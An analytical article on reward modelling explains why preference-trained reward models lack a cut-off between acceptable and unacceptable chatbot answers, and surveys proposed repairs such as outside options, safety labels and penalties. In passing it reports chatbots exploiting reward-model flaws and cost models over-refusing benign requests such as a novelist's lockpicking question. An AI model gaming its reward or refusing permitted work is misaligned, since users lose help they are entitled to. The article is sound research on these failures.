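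Wang and colleagues used this idea to train a chatbot to be harmless. They counted an answer as good if a reward model for harmlessness scored it above a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 of the starting model's own answers to each prompt and estimated the score that only the top 15% reached, because a stock refusal would have been too easy to beat.

Reward models seem to rank refusals above clearly harmful answers. The original RewardBench has 100 prompts that test whether a reward model prefers a refusal to a dangerous answer, and 100 that test the same for offensive answers, according to *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025). The safety section of RewardBench 2 is harder. Each of its 450 prompts has one answer that declines and three that comply. The leading reward models and AI judges picked the right answer 88–97% of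 the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

But a reward model that overrated refusals would also do well on items like these. The reference point would then be too high, and acceptable answers would fall below it. Other benchmarks don't test for this. For example, *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on diverse preferences, discards any safety item in which one of the answers is a standard refusal.

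The reference point also depends on what judges are asked. If they are asked which answer they would rather receive, some will prefer the exaggerated letter to a refusal because the letter is more useful, and it may score above zero. Hard choices cause a different error. If judges split evenly between the honest letter and the refusal, the honest letter scores exactly zero, even if all of them find it acceptable.

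An answer can also be unacceptable even though it ranks above a refusal. When a user asks how to help someone who has stopped breathing, refusing is probably one of the worst things a chatbot can do, so a vague and incomplete answer would rank higher and still be unacceptable.

### The least bad answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a letter falsely certifying that a friend is a licensed nurse. The chatbot writes 16 letters, and all of them make the false claim. Best-of-N returns the letter with the highest score, which is perhaps the best written. That score can't be used to detect the problem, because the constant added to every score for this prompt is arbitrary, so the winning letter could score −2 or 7.

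Writing more letters helps only if the chatbot sometimes writes an acceptable one. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being acceptable, the chance that all 16 are unacceptable is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%, and with 32 attempts it is still 19%. A larger set of bad letters also gives the reward model more chances to overrate one. Rho and Lee (2025) report in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* that failures of this kind more than doubled as the number of attempts rose from 1 to 32.

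RLHF has a similar limit. The formula multiplies the starting model's probabilities, so if that model always certifies the friend, training can only shift probability from one false letter to another.

Developers can avoid the worst of this by adding a stock refusal to the candidates. Best-of-N then returns the refusal whenever every letter ranks below it, without needing a zero point. But this depends on how well the reward model ranks refusals, and that ranking has all the weaknesses just described.

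Standard benchmarks can't show how often least-bad selection happens, because they leave out prompts where every answer is wrong. Every set of answers in RewardBench 2 contains at least one correct answer, and the benchmarks behind *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* keep only questions that have both correct and incorrect answers.

### Comparing scores across prompts

Some uses of a reward model compare the scores of answers to different prompts. A developer might keep the highest-scoring 30% of a large pool of answers as training data, or block every answer below a fixed score.

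Suppose the pool contains the four letters and the two tax answers from the earlier example, where the sound answer scored 8 and the fraudulent one 5. Keeping the top half of the pool would keep both tax answers and the honest letter, so the fraudulent advice would be included and the polite refusal left out. A filter that blocks scores below 0.5 would separate the letters correctly but let the fraudulent tax advice through. Subtracting 6.5 from both tax scores would fit the same comparisons equally well, and the filter would then block the fraudulent advice.

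In practice, the constants are not completely arbitrary, because one network scores every prompt. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested how useful the constants are. They took 378 prompts with four answers each, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. With each of six reward models, three trained on pairs and three on ratings, they kept the 30% of answers that the model scored highest. The selected answers had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible one.

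The researchers then removed most of the information about each prompt's level by subtracting the reward model's average score for other answers to the same prompt. This left the ranking within each prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the selected answers fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Two models trained on pairs had the largest drops. Pair-trained models evidently learn something about which prompts have good answers, even though their loss doesn't require it.

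Learning from ratings still worked better when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on the same data. The model trained on ratings selected answers rated 0.18 points higher than those the Bradley-Terry model selected. They also compared two versions of the rating loss, one of which omitted each prompt's average rating. The version without the averages ranked slightly more same-prompt pairs correctly (76.1% against 75.3%), so anyone choosing by pairs alone would have picked it, but the answers it selected were rated 0.12 points lower.

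Fixed thresholds were less reliable. A threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of the dataset kept 26–35% of those in the other half. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, the same threshold kept 46–60% for five of the six models. Some of that increase may reflect real differences between the datasets, which had different answers and raters. But in HelpSteer2, people's average ratings hardly varied between prompts, while 34–64% of the variation in the reward models' scores was between prompts, so a fixed threshold on those scores would partly sort prompts instead of answers.

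These results are about helpfulness. The claim that a filter could fail in the same way on moral verdicts rests only on argument. The errors could be more serious there, because prompts about fraud may have mostly bad answers, while prompts about soup have hardly any.

The argument that order is enough doesn't remove this problem, because Sun and colleagues require the order to be correct across answers to different prompts, and comparisons within each prompt can't guarantee that. They recommend comparing answers across prompts. They prove that, under certain assumptions, annotators will label these pairs correctly more often than pairs from the same prompt, because the answers tend to differ more in quality.

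Developers could then ask a judge whether the fraudulent tax advice is worse than the exaggerated letter, much as Thurstone asked students to compare forgery with bootlegging. Enough of these comparisons would put all the answers on one scale. Developers would still have to find the cut-off, but they could look for one that covers every prompt instead of one per prompt, provided that judges apply the same standard everywhere.

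### When a prohibition becomes a price

Developers often want a chatbot to be both helpful and harmless, so they train a reward model for each and add the scores. Suppose 95% of judges say the honest letter is less harmful than the exaggerated one, which gives a gap of about 3 on the Bradley-Terry scale. The friend badly needs the job, and 98% of judges say the exaggerated letter is more helpful, a gap of about 4:

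| Letter | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Exaggerated | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The unacceptable letter's total score is 1 point higher than the honest letter's. Best-of-N would choose it every time, and RLHF with β = 1 would multiply its odds against the honest letter by about 2.7. Both reward models have the order right, but a correct order for each quality doesn't guarantee a correct order once developers add the scores.

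Shifting the zero wouldn't help either, because the constants cancel here too. The sum has no rule that an answer below the harmlessness cut-off loses no matter how helpful it is. With any finite weight on harmlessness, a large enough gap in helpfulness can outweigh it. Doubling the weight, for example, would make the honest letter win by 6 to 4, but a helpfulness gap of 7 would reverse the result again. A gap that large requires about 99.9% agreement on which answer is more helpful, which is easy to reach when one is obviously more useful.

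A deontologist would object to any trade-off that could justify exaggerating the letter, and even a utilitarian, who accepts trade-offs, should object to how this one is made. The exaggerated letter wins because 98% is more than 95%, and neither figure measures how much the letter would help the friend or harm the employer.

Wang and colleagues propose limiting how much one quality can make up for another. They replace each score r with log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a reference answer, such as the stock refusal. This is the logarithm of the predicted chance that judges prefer the answer to the reference. Since that chance can't exceed 100%, extra helpfulness soon adds almost nothing, while a very harmful answer keeps losing points as it gets worse.

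In their example, 90% of judges prefer one answer to the reference on each of two qualities. For another answer, the figures are 99% on one quality and 45% on the other. The ordinary scores add up to 4.39 for each answer, so training would not favor either. With the new scores, training favors the answer that is good on both qualities by (0.90 × 0.90)/(0.99 × 0.45), or about 1.8 to 1. That is an improvement, but honesty can still be traded against helpfulness, so a sufficiently unhelpful honest letter could lose to a dishonest one.

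Wang and colleagues also trained a small chatbot with each kind of sum. In an AI judge's ratings, the new scores worked better at every strength of the drift penalty, and chatbots trained on the ordinary sum usually did worse on either helpfulness or harmlessness. This fits the argument, but the improvement may have another cause, because the new scores also discourage chatbots from exploiting flaws in the reward models. The claim that summed rewards will override a moral prohibition therefore rests mainly on arithmetic.

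Some developers avoid adding harm to the other scores by training a separate model of harm and setting a limit on its score. But a single reward model can still trade harm against other qualities internally, as when good prose and formatting outweigh fraud.

### Can reward models tell right from wrong?

All of these uses assume that a reward model can recognize the moral difference between two answers. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested this in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* by converting several moral datasets into pairs. They evaluated 27 models and looked closely at five strong reward models.

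Each story in the Moral Stories dataset describes a situation and two ways of acting in it. In one, Jerry is late for work and can't find his toothbrush, but his partner's is in the bathroom. He either buys a new one and brushes his teeth at work or uses his partner's. The researchers left out the norm against using other people's toothbrushes, so the reward models had to supply it. The five models preferred the better action in 88–95% of 1,000 pairs. But the text also included what happened after each action. Jerry gets a compliment on his teeth if he buys a toothbrush, and his partner throws him out if he doesn't. These endings may account for part of the models' success.

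The results for ETHICS, the dataset by Hendrycks and colleagues, depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Its everyday morality section includes pairs of nearly identical short descriptions, one of an acceptable act and one of an unacceptable act. Ghazaryan and Dönmez first used a prompt that asked whether the following action was morally acceptable, with each description as the answer. The five models scored the acceptable act higher in 39–89% of pairs. When the prompt instead asked for a description of a morally acceptable action, the range rose to 96–99.6% on the same acts, and the largest model went from 39.4% to 99.6%.

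The original prompt was a poor test because it asked a yes-or-no question, which a description of an act doesn't answer. With a sensible prompt, the models clearly distinguished acceptable from unacceptable acts. This is strong evidence that reward models trained on pairs can learn moral distinctions, at least when the two texts are otherwise similar.

The models did much worse on long Reddit posts, each of which tells a different story. The researchers estimated that a randomly chosen acceptable post would outscore a randomly chosen unacceptable one 55–66% of the time on the standard test and 51–55% of the time on a harder one. Chance would give 50%. Better wording barely helped, and Ghazaryan and Dönmez conclude that the posts themselves are hard.

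The missing zero point can't explain this failure, because every post had the same prompt and therefore the same constant. More likely, differences in the stories' length, tone, detail and subject outweigh the moral difference. Judging these stories is also closer to giving a moral verdict than comparing the short pairs is, because each story has to be judged without a near-identical alternative. Real answers to a difficult request probably fall between the two cases.

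A reward model that scores well on general benchmarks may still be poor at telling morally better actions from worse ones. Across 24 models, the original RewardBench score had a correlation of 0.80 with average accuracy on safety, Moral Stories and ETHICS. Among the 13 dedicated reward models, the correlation was only 0.48 and was not statistically significant. One model with a RewardBench score of 94.0, the second highest of the group, chose the better action in only 65% of the Moral Stories pairs.

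The Ties section of RewardBench 2 comes closest to testing whether scores form categories. It has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the spread among the correct answers. The scores of the four reference letters would meet the first requirement but fail the second. The refusal scores 1 point above the exaggerated letter and the honest letter scores 1 point above the refusal, so the gap is no larger than the spread.

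The leading models in Malik and colleagues' evaluation scored between 67 and 91 out of 100 on Ties, which means many of them clearly separated right answers from wrong ones. But Ties uses questions whose answers almost everyone agrees on, such as the colors of the rainbow. A moral version would need some prompts with several acceptable answers of very different kinds, like the honest letter and the refusal, and others where every answer is unacceptable.

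## Can the line between acceptable and unacceptable be put back?

To find where acceptable answers end, developers need some judgment of answers on their own. It can be a rejection, a label, a grade or a check against a rule. The available repairs differ in what they ask of annotators and in which view of a moral verdict they suit:

| Repair | What annotators supply | Cut-off | Category set by a rule | Incommensurable options |
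|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside option | Choices that may reject every answer | Yes | Only if judges reject every violation | No |
| Pairs with safety labels | Comparisons, and a label for each answer | Yes | Yes, if the labels follow the rule | No |
| Pairs with ties | Comparisons that may end in a tie | No | Groups answers, but not into acceptable and unacceptable | No, treats them as nearly equal |
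| Ordered grades | A grade for each answer, often with comparisons | Yes, if one grade boundary is the moral line | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| Labels alone | A label for each answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fixed penalty | Labels, and comparisons of helpfulness | Yes | Yes, if the penalty outweighs everything else | No |
| Rules checked one by one | A yes or no for each rule | Yes | Yes | Yes, if nobody adds up the results |

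### Letting judges reject every answer

An outside option lets the judge turn down everything on offer, as a shopper can leave without buying. Rho and Lee add one to reward modeling by giving rejection a fixed score of zero. If a judge sees *J* answers with scores *r*, the chances of choosing answer *i* and of rejecting them all are

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{r_j}}, \qquad P(\text{reject all}) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{r_j}}.$$

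The 1 in each formula is e⁰, the weight of rejecting every answer. An answer's score is the log odds that a judge picks it over rejecting everything. An answer with a positive score is therefore acceptable, in the sense that judges would accept it more often than not.

Suppose the cut-off for the four reference letters was 0.5 on the old scale. Measured from that cut-off, their new scores are 1.5 (honest), 0.5 (refusal), −0.5 (exaggerated) and −2.5 (invented credentials). Judges should reject both letters 59% of the time when they see the two dishonest ones, but only 14% of the time when they see the two acceptable ones. Adding a constant to every score would change these rates (adding 1 would lower the 59% to 35%), so the data now determine the constant.

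The cut-off can vary with the prompt, since judges may tolerate small errors in a story but not in a factual answer. The outside option also lets a judge reject vague advice about someone who has stopped breathing. If a stock refusal were the reference point, that advice would count as acceptable because it is better than a refusal.

The formula still relies on Luce's choice axiom, which Rho and Lee consider tolerable when all the answers are to one prompt. But near-copies of an answer can distort the formula's predictions. It predicts that judges reject the exaggerated letter 62% of the time when they see it alone, but only 45% when they see two copies. Real judges would presumably reject the two copies as often as the single letter. If every training example paired an answer with a near-copy, the fitted scores would be too low by ln 2, or 0.69. The polite refusal's score would fall from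 0.5 to −0.19, and the refusal would count as unacceptable.

Developers must also keep every rejection in the data. The makers of HelpSteer2-Preference discarded theirs, and even thinning them out moves the zero. Suppose judges reject both answers 60% of the time and choose each answer 20% of the time. A developer who resamples the data so that each outcome makes up a third of it raises every score by

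$$\ln\frac{1/3}{0.2} - \ln\frac{1/3}{0.6} = \ln 3 \approx 1.1.$$

The exaggerated letter then goes from −0.5 to 0.6 and passes. Rho and Lee advise developers to treat frequent rejections as a sign that the language model needs better training.

### What the outside option achieved in a test

Rho and Lee tested their method on film reviews, not moral judgments. A small language model continued the openings of negative reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored the results. Positive continuations counted as acceptable and negative ones as unacceptable. The researchers added random noise to the scores to simulate someone choosing one of two continuations or rejecting both. They trained a reward model on 10,000 of these choices and tested it on 1,000 new prompts.

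A false acceptance occurred when best-of-N selected an unacceptable answer that the reward model had scored above zero. The number of false acceptances rose from 104 with one attempt to 210 with 32 attempts, although the average quality of the selected answers improved.

Rho and Lee therefore generate answers in batches, stop when one scores above a threshold, and raise that threshold as the number of answers grows. They set it so that the best of N answers to a hard prompt is no more likely to clear it than a single answer is to score above zero. If 95% of single answers to hard prompts score below zero, the threshold for 16 answers has to be higher than the scores of 99.7% (0.95^(1/16)) of single answers. In the experiment, the threshold was 0.60 after 16 answers and 0.75 after 32.

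| Method | False acceptances | Share of acceptable answers it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, cut-off at zero | 210 | 95.4% |
| Two batches of 16, cut-off at zero | 225 | 95.4% |
| Two batches of 16, raised cut-off | 63 | 65.7% |

The zero point alone did not reduce false acceptances. The raised cut-off reduced them by 70%, but it also made the system reject about a third of the acceptable answers. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a chatbot that can hand a difficult request to a person.

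The simulated judge's choices matched the formula's assumptions exactly, so the experiment can't show whether people's rejections do. Sentiment also has an obvious midpoint between positive and negative, while people disagree about where the moral cut-off lies.

### An imaginary answer on the boundary

Developers can also keep ordinary comparisons and add a label to each answer, as *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) did for harm. Crowdworkers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labeled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then compared answers twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. Separating the two questions raised agreement between crowdworkers from 62% for a single overall preference to 67% for safety and 69% for helpfulness.

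The harmlessness data train a cost model, which works like a reward model except that a higher score means more harm. Let *c* be an answer's cost, with *w* for the more harmful answer in a pair and *l* for the less harmful one. Let *s* be +1 for an answer labeled unsafe and −1 for one labeled safe. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(c_w - c_l) - \log\sigma(s_w c_w) - \log\sigma(s_l c_l).$$

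The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Dai and colleagues derive the other two from an imaginary answer with a cost of zero, exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. Labeling an answer unsafe means judging it more harmful than the imaginary one, so each label acts as one more comparison. Adding a constant to every cost now changes the loss, which gives the scale a zero point that applies to all prompts.

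The next step trains a chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping its cost at or below zero. Ideally that limit would apply to every answer, but Dai and colleagues found this hard to enforce and limited the average instead. If 80% of a chatbot's answers have a cost of −1 and the other 20% have a cost of +3, the average is −0.2, so the chatbot would pass. Developers can guard against this by requiring a lower average.

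Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on a set of test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%. The method adjusts the weight on harm during training, increasing it when the average cost is too high. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and each balanced helpfulness and harmlessness less well. A classifier trained only to predict safety, used in place of the cost model, reduced harm much less, which suggests the comparisons added something the labels lacked.

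### Can the comparisons outweigh the labels?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the comparisons can push an answer across the boundary in spite of its label. In their example, annotators label two kinds of answer safe but always call the second more harmful than the first. The first has a fixed cost of −0.9. Comparisons push the second answer's cost *c* up, and its safe label pushes it down. For *K* answers, they count K(K − 1)/2 comparisons but only *K* labels, so the pushes balance when

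$$\frac{K-1}{2}\,\big[1-\sigma(c+0.9)\big] = \sigma(c).$$

With five answers, there are ten comparisons but only five labels. At *c* = 0.1, the left side of the equation is 0.54 and the right side is 0.52, so the solution is a cost of about +0.1, and the cost model classifies an answer labeled safe as unsafe. With three answers, there are as many labels as comparisons, and the same equation gives a cost of −0.45, which the model classifies as safe.

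But the loss in *Safe RLHF* includes both answers' labels every time it uses a pair. Ten comparisons therefore include ten labels for the second answer, so the factor (K − 1)/2 becomes 1 and the cost stays at −0.45 however many answers there are. The counterexample applies to a loss that uses labels less often than comparisons. It is a good reason to check how much weight labels and comparisons each get, but it doesn't show that the published formula misplaces safe answers.

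There is better evidence that the cost model puts answers on the wrong side of the line in practice. Pandit and colleagues collected 1,000 answers from a chatbot trained with Safe RLHF. People judged at least 714 of them safe, but the cost model put only 94 on the safe side of zero. In another example, a novelist asked how a character could realistically pick a lock. The answer said that it takes a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith, and the cost model marked it unsafe.

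Pandit and colleagues attribute such mistakes partly to sensitive words, like "dangerous" or "lock picking". If that is right, the comparisons may not be the cause, because a network trained only on labels could also learn to rely on those words. A loss can set zero as the line between acceptable and unacceptable answers in the training data, but the network may still put new answers on the wrong side.

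### A safety guarantee without a fixed zero

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) removes the label terms from the cost model and trains it on comparisons alone, but still treats zero as the limit above which an answer is harmful. The method trains a chatbot, measures the average cost of its answers to held-out prompts, and accepts the chatbot only if an upper confidence bound on that average is at or below the limit. In 30 trials with a limit of zero, the method never returned a chatbot that exceeded the limit on a larger test set.

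The description of the cost model includes no step that ties a cost of zero to a judgment of safety. If 5 were subtracted from every cost, the model would fit the comparisons equally well, but a chatbot that had failed the test might pass. The guarantee therefore covers the cost model's average score, but not whether people would find the answers acceptable.

The method may still make chatbots safer. When GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts for harmlessness, it preferred the new method's answers in 46% of cases and a Safe RLHF chatbot's in 29%. This comparison doesn't depend on where zero is set. Chittepu and colleagues also tried stricter limits of −4, −7, −9 and −12. In one trial at each limit, their method met all four, while Safe RLHF failed at −9 and −12. But the comparisons don't show which of those limits, if any, separates acceptable from unacceptable chatbots.

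### What ties add

Allowing ties removes the need to pick a winner between two equally good letters. In the model by Rao and Kupper, a judge calls a tie when the perceived difference between two answers is below a threshold α:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A-r_B-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \sigma(r_A-r_B+\alpha)-\sigma(r_A-r_B-\alpha).$$

If the honest letter scores 1 higher than the refusal and α is 1, the model predicts that 50% of judges will prefer the honest letter, 12% will prefer the refusal and 38% will call a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) builds this model and Davidson's into direct preference optimization. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes a simpler method that counts each tie as half a win and half a loss. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from modeling ties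 but leaves datasets with human-labeled ties to future work.

As Fang and colleagues explain, the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models use only the difference between two scores, so a tie still doesn't show whether both letters are honest or both fraudulent. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes α and −α as cut-points, but they apply to the difference between scores, not to the scores themselves. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also uses cut-points on the difference, and learns from data how large it must be before judges move from one level of preference to the next. Neither kind of cut-point can show where a single letter stops being acceptable.

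Tie models can represent incommensurable options only to a limited extent. Suppose 95% of judges prefer an honest letter with one extra example to the same letter without it, but most call a tie when they compare either version with the refusal. A tie model can fit these judgments if α is large enough, but the basic Bradley-Terry model can't.

With a second extra example, the model no longer fits. If 95% of judges also prefer the letter with two examples to the letter with one, the scores of the original and the twice-improved letter must differ by 2(α + ln 19). The refusal's score is then at least α + ln 19 away from one of those two scores, so the model must predict that at least 95% of judges will pick a winner between the refusal and that letter. But a judge who is torn between writing a letter and declining could easily stay torn after both improvements.

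### Grades and labels for single answers

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) combines pairs with grades. Its reward model gives each answer a probability for every rating from 1 to 9 instead of a single score. The chance that one answer beats another is the chance that a rating drawn from the first answer's distribution is higher than one drawn from the second's. If the honest letter is equally likely to get a 6 or an 8 and the refusal always gets a 7, the honest letter wins half the time.

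Training on pairs alone would push every chosen answer toward a rating of 9 and every rejected one toward 1, even if both were good. The researchers therefore add grades. Training then pushes answers graded "bad" toward ratings of 1 to 3, "normal" toward 4 to 6 and "good" toward 7 to 9. When this works, two letters graded "good" differ by at most two points, and better prose cannot raise a fraudulent letter graded "bad" above 3.

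For a model with 32 billion parameters, the grades reduced calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, from 10.6% to 5.2%. Ranking accuracy rose from 66.1% to 67.3% on a benchmark of verifiable answers but fell from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench. The paper suggests that noisy grades may be responsible, because an AI assigned most of them, with only simple manual correction.

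In a test on role-playing, 69% of the answers were bad. More careful human grades raised the share of cases in which the highest-scoring answer was not bad from 56% to 59%, compared with 31% for a random pick. A grade works as a moral cut-off only if the instructions define it as one. Otherwise, annotators may grade an honest letter "bad" just because it is dull.

A distribution over ratings can preserve disagreement that an average would hide. If half the judges give a letter a 2 and half give it an 8, the distribution can have two peaks, while the average of 5 would suggest a mediocre letter. But distributions can't show that two good letters are incommensurable, because separate ratings of each letter don't record whether anyone could compare them.

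The simplest alternative is to give each answer its own yes-or-no label. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), introduced in 2024, trains a language model directly on answers labeled desirable or undesirable. Rho and Lee object that researchers often treat the chosen answer in a pair as desirable, even though both answers may be bad.

Pandit and colleagues collected safe or unsafe labels for 2,500 answers and trained a classifier on them. On XSTest, an outside benchmark of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming, the classifier scored 0.91 out of 1, human judges 0.89, and the Safe RLHF cost model 0.07. People judged the chatbot trained with this classifier less harmful than a Safe RLHF chatbot in 59% of comparisons, counting ties as half, and more helpful in 54%.

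This seems to contradict Dai and colleagues, who found that a classifier alone did worse than their combined cost model. But Pandit and colleagues also used different training examples and a different penalty for harm, and acknowledge that they did not separate the classifier's effect from the penalty's. Well-chosen examples may have mattered more than leaving out comparisons.

Labels fit the view that a verdict is a category, because they don't rank one permitted act above another. They also leave out how serious a wrong is, which matters to anyone who thinks wrongs come in degrees. The exaggerated letter and the one with invented credentials get the same label. A classifier may still give them different scores, but the scores reflect confidence in the label, not the seriousness of the wrong.

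### Penalties that helpfulness can't outweigh

Once answers have labels, developers can subtract a large penalty from every unacceptable one. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, write the adjusted score as *r* − *Cs*, where *r* measures helpfulness, *s* is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, and *C* is the penalty. In the ideal result of RLHF, the trained model's probabilities become

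$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y)-C s(x,y))/\beta}.$$

Applied to the four letters, with their original scores, the same starting model and β = 1, a penalty of 5 has a large effect:

| Letter | Share without a penalty | Share with a penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 33% | 62% |
| Polite refusal | 20% | 38% |
| Exaggerated | 45% | 0.6% |
| Invented credentials | 2% | 0.03% |

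If unacceptable responses receive a penalty larger than any possible difference in helpfulness, every acceptable response scores higher than every unacceptable one, as in a lexical ordering. The exaggerated letter then can't outscore an acceptable one, however badly the friend needs the job.

The penalty has no effect when every answer is unacceptable, because each answer loses the same *C*, which cancels just as an added constant does.

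Very large penalties also make training unstable. Nguyen and colleagues get much of the same effect with a moderate penalty by editing the pairs before training. If the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap the two so that the safe one is preferred. If both are unsafe, they drop the pair. Dropping these pairs makes sense if the model should never write either answer, but it discards evidence about which of two wrongs is worse.

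Pandit and colleagues apply a penalty only when the average cost exceeds a limit *d*. Their training objective is

$$\text{average helpfulness} - \lambda \max(0,\ \text{average cost} - d).$$

If helpfulness scores lie between 0 and 10, a weight λ of 100 ensures that the chatbot scoring best on this objective exceeds the limit by at most 10/100, or 0.1. With any larger excess, the penalty would outweigh the greatest possible gain in helpfulness. The limit still applies to an average, so some answers can be unacceptable if enough others are very safe.

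For best-of-N, the penalty applies to each answer separately. If at least one candidate is within the limit, the selected answer exceeds it by at most the same 0.1. Both results depend on the cost model being right about which answers are harmful.

In the experiments, a weight of 30 put the answers to all test prompts on the safe side of the line, but many became much less helpful. A weight that varied between 3 and 10 left many answers to adversarial prompts unsafe. A large penalty also makes labeling errors more serious, because a harmless answer wrongly labeled unacceptable is penalized as heavily as a fraudulent one.

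### Checking written rules

Developers can also replace the overall verdict with a list of specific questions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that preference datasets can include annotations for individual rules, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* lists rule-based rewards among the main types of reward model. The 14 harm categories in *Safe RLHF* are such a list, since failing any one makes an answer unsafe.

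Whether a rubric can restore the line between acceptable and unacceptable answers depends on how developers combine its results. Suppose a rubric for reference letters checks whether the letter is true, suits the job, is warm and is well written. A letter with invented credentials could pass every check except truth, while a polite refusal might pass only truth and good writing. The fraudulent letter scores higher if each check is worth a point, but it fails if truth is required of every answer.

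Separate rules can also leave two answers unranked. For example, a system could make truth a condition, then check whether an answer is useful to the friend and whether it avoids misleading the employer by omission. The exaggerated letter fails the condition. Of the two checks, the honest letter passes only the one for usefulness and the refusal passes only the one for omission. Since neither passes every check the other does, the system can leave them unranked. This handles the cut-off, the category and the incommensurable pair, but someone has to decide which rules are conditions and which are only considerations.

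Small errors add up over a long list of conditions. If a judge wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time on each of 14 independent checks, a safe answer has a 25% chance of failing at least one. A list also omits any wrong that its writers did not foresee, which a judge giving an overall verdict might notice.

### When judges draw the line in different places

The main objection to absolute labels is that they drift as judges apply stricter or more lenient standards, a difference that comparisons cancel.

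Drift can even destroy an order on which everyone agrees. On the original scale, the strict judge had a cut-off of 1.5 and the lenient judge had one of −1. If each labels all four letters, the results are:

| Letter | Score | Strict judge | Lenient judge | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2 | Accept | Accept | 100% |
| Polite refusal | 1 | Reject | Accept | 50% |
| Exaggerated | 0 | Reject | Accept | 50% |
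| Invented credentials | −2 | Reject | Reject | 0% |

A model trained only on these labels would give the refusal and the exaggerated letter the same score, although both judges think the refusal is better. A single comparison from either judge would separate the two responses. This is a strong argument for collecting comparisons as well as labels.

Clearer instructions can reduce drift, but they also change where annotators draw the line. Pandit and colleagues told annotators to label an answer unsafe if it contained information that could help someone cause harm, whatever the user's apparent intent. Annotators who follow that rule will agree more often, but they may have to label an explanation of computer hacking unsafe even if it was written for a security course. Their labels then show how well they applied the developers' rule rather than where they would have drawn the line themselves.

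A statistical model can instead give each judge a separate cut-off. If answer *y* has score *r* and judge *j* has cut-off τ, the chance that the judge accepts the answer is

$$P(j \text{ accepts } y) = \sigma(r_y - \tau_j).$$

If the model gives each judge a cut-off, comparisons help determine the distances between answers, and each judge's labels help locate that judge's cut-off. Adding the same constant to every score and cut-off still doesn't change the model's predictions, but the data now determine the distance from an answer to a cut-off. To fit this model, developers have to record who gave each label and collect enough labels from each judge, including some on answers near the cut-off. If strictness varies by subject, as it probably does between white lies and medical fraud, the model needs more than one cut-off per judge.

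This approach treats strictness as part of a judge's moral view rather than noise to remove. Developers would still have to choose whose cut-off a chatbot should follow. They might use the median judge's cut-off for reference letters and a stricter one for medical certificates, where a mistake could kill someone.
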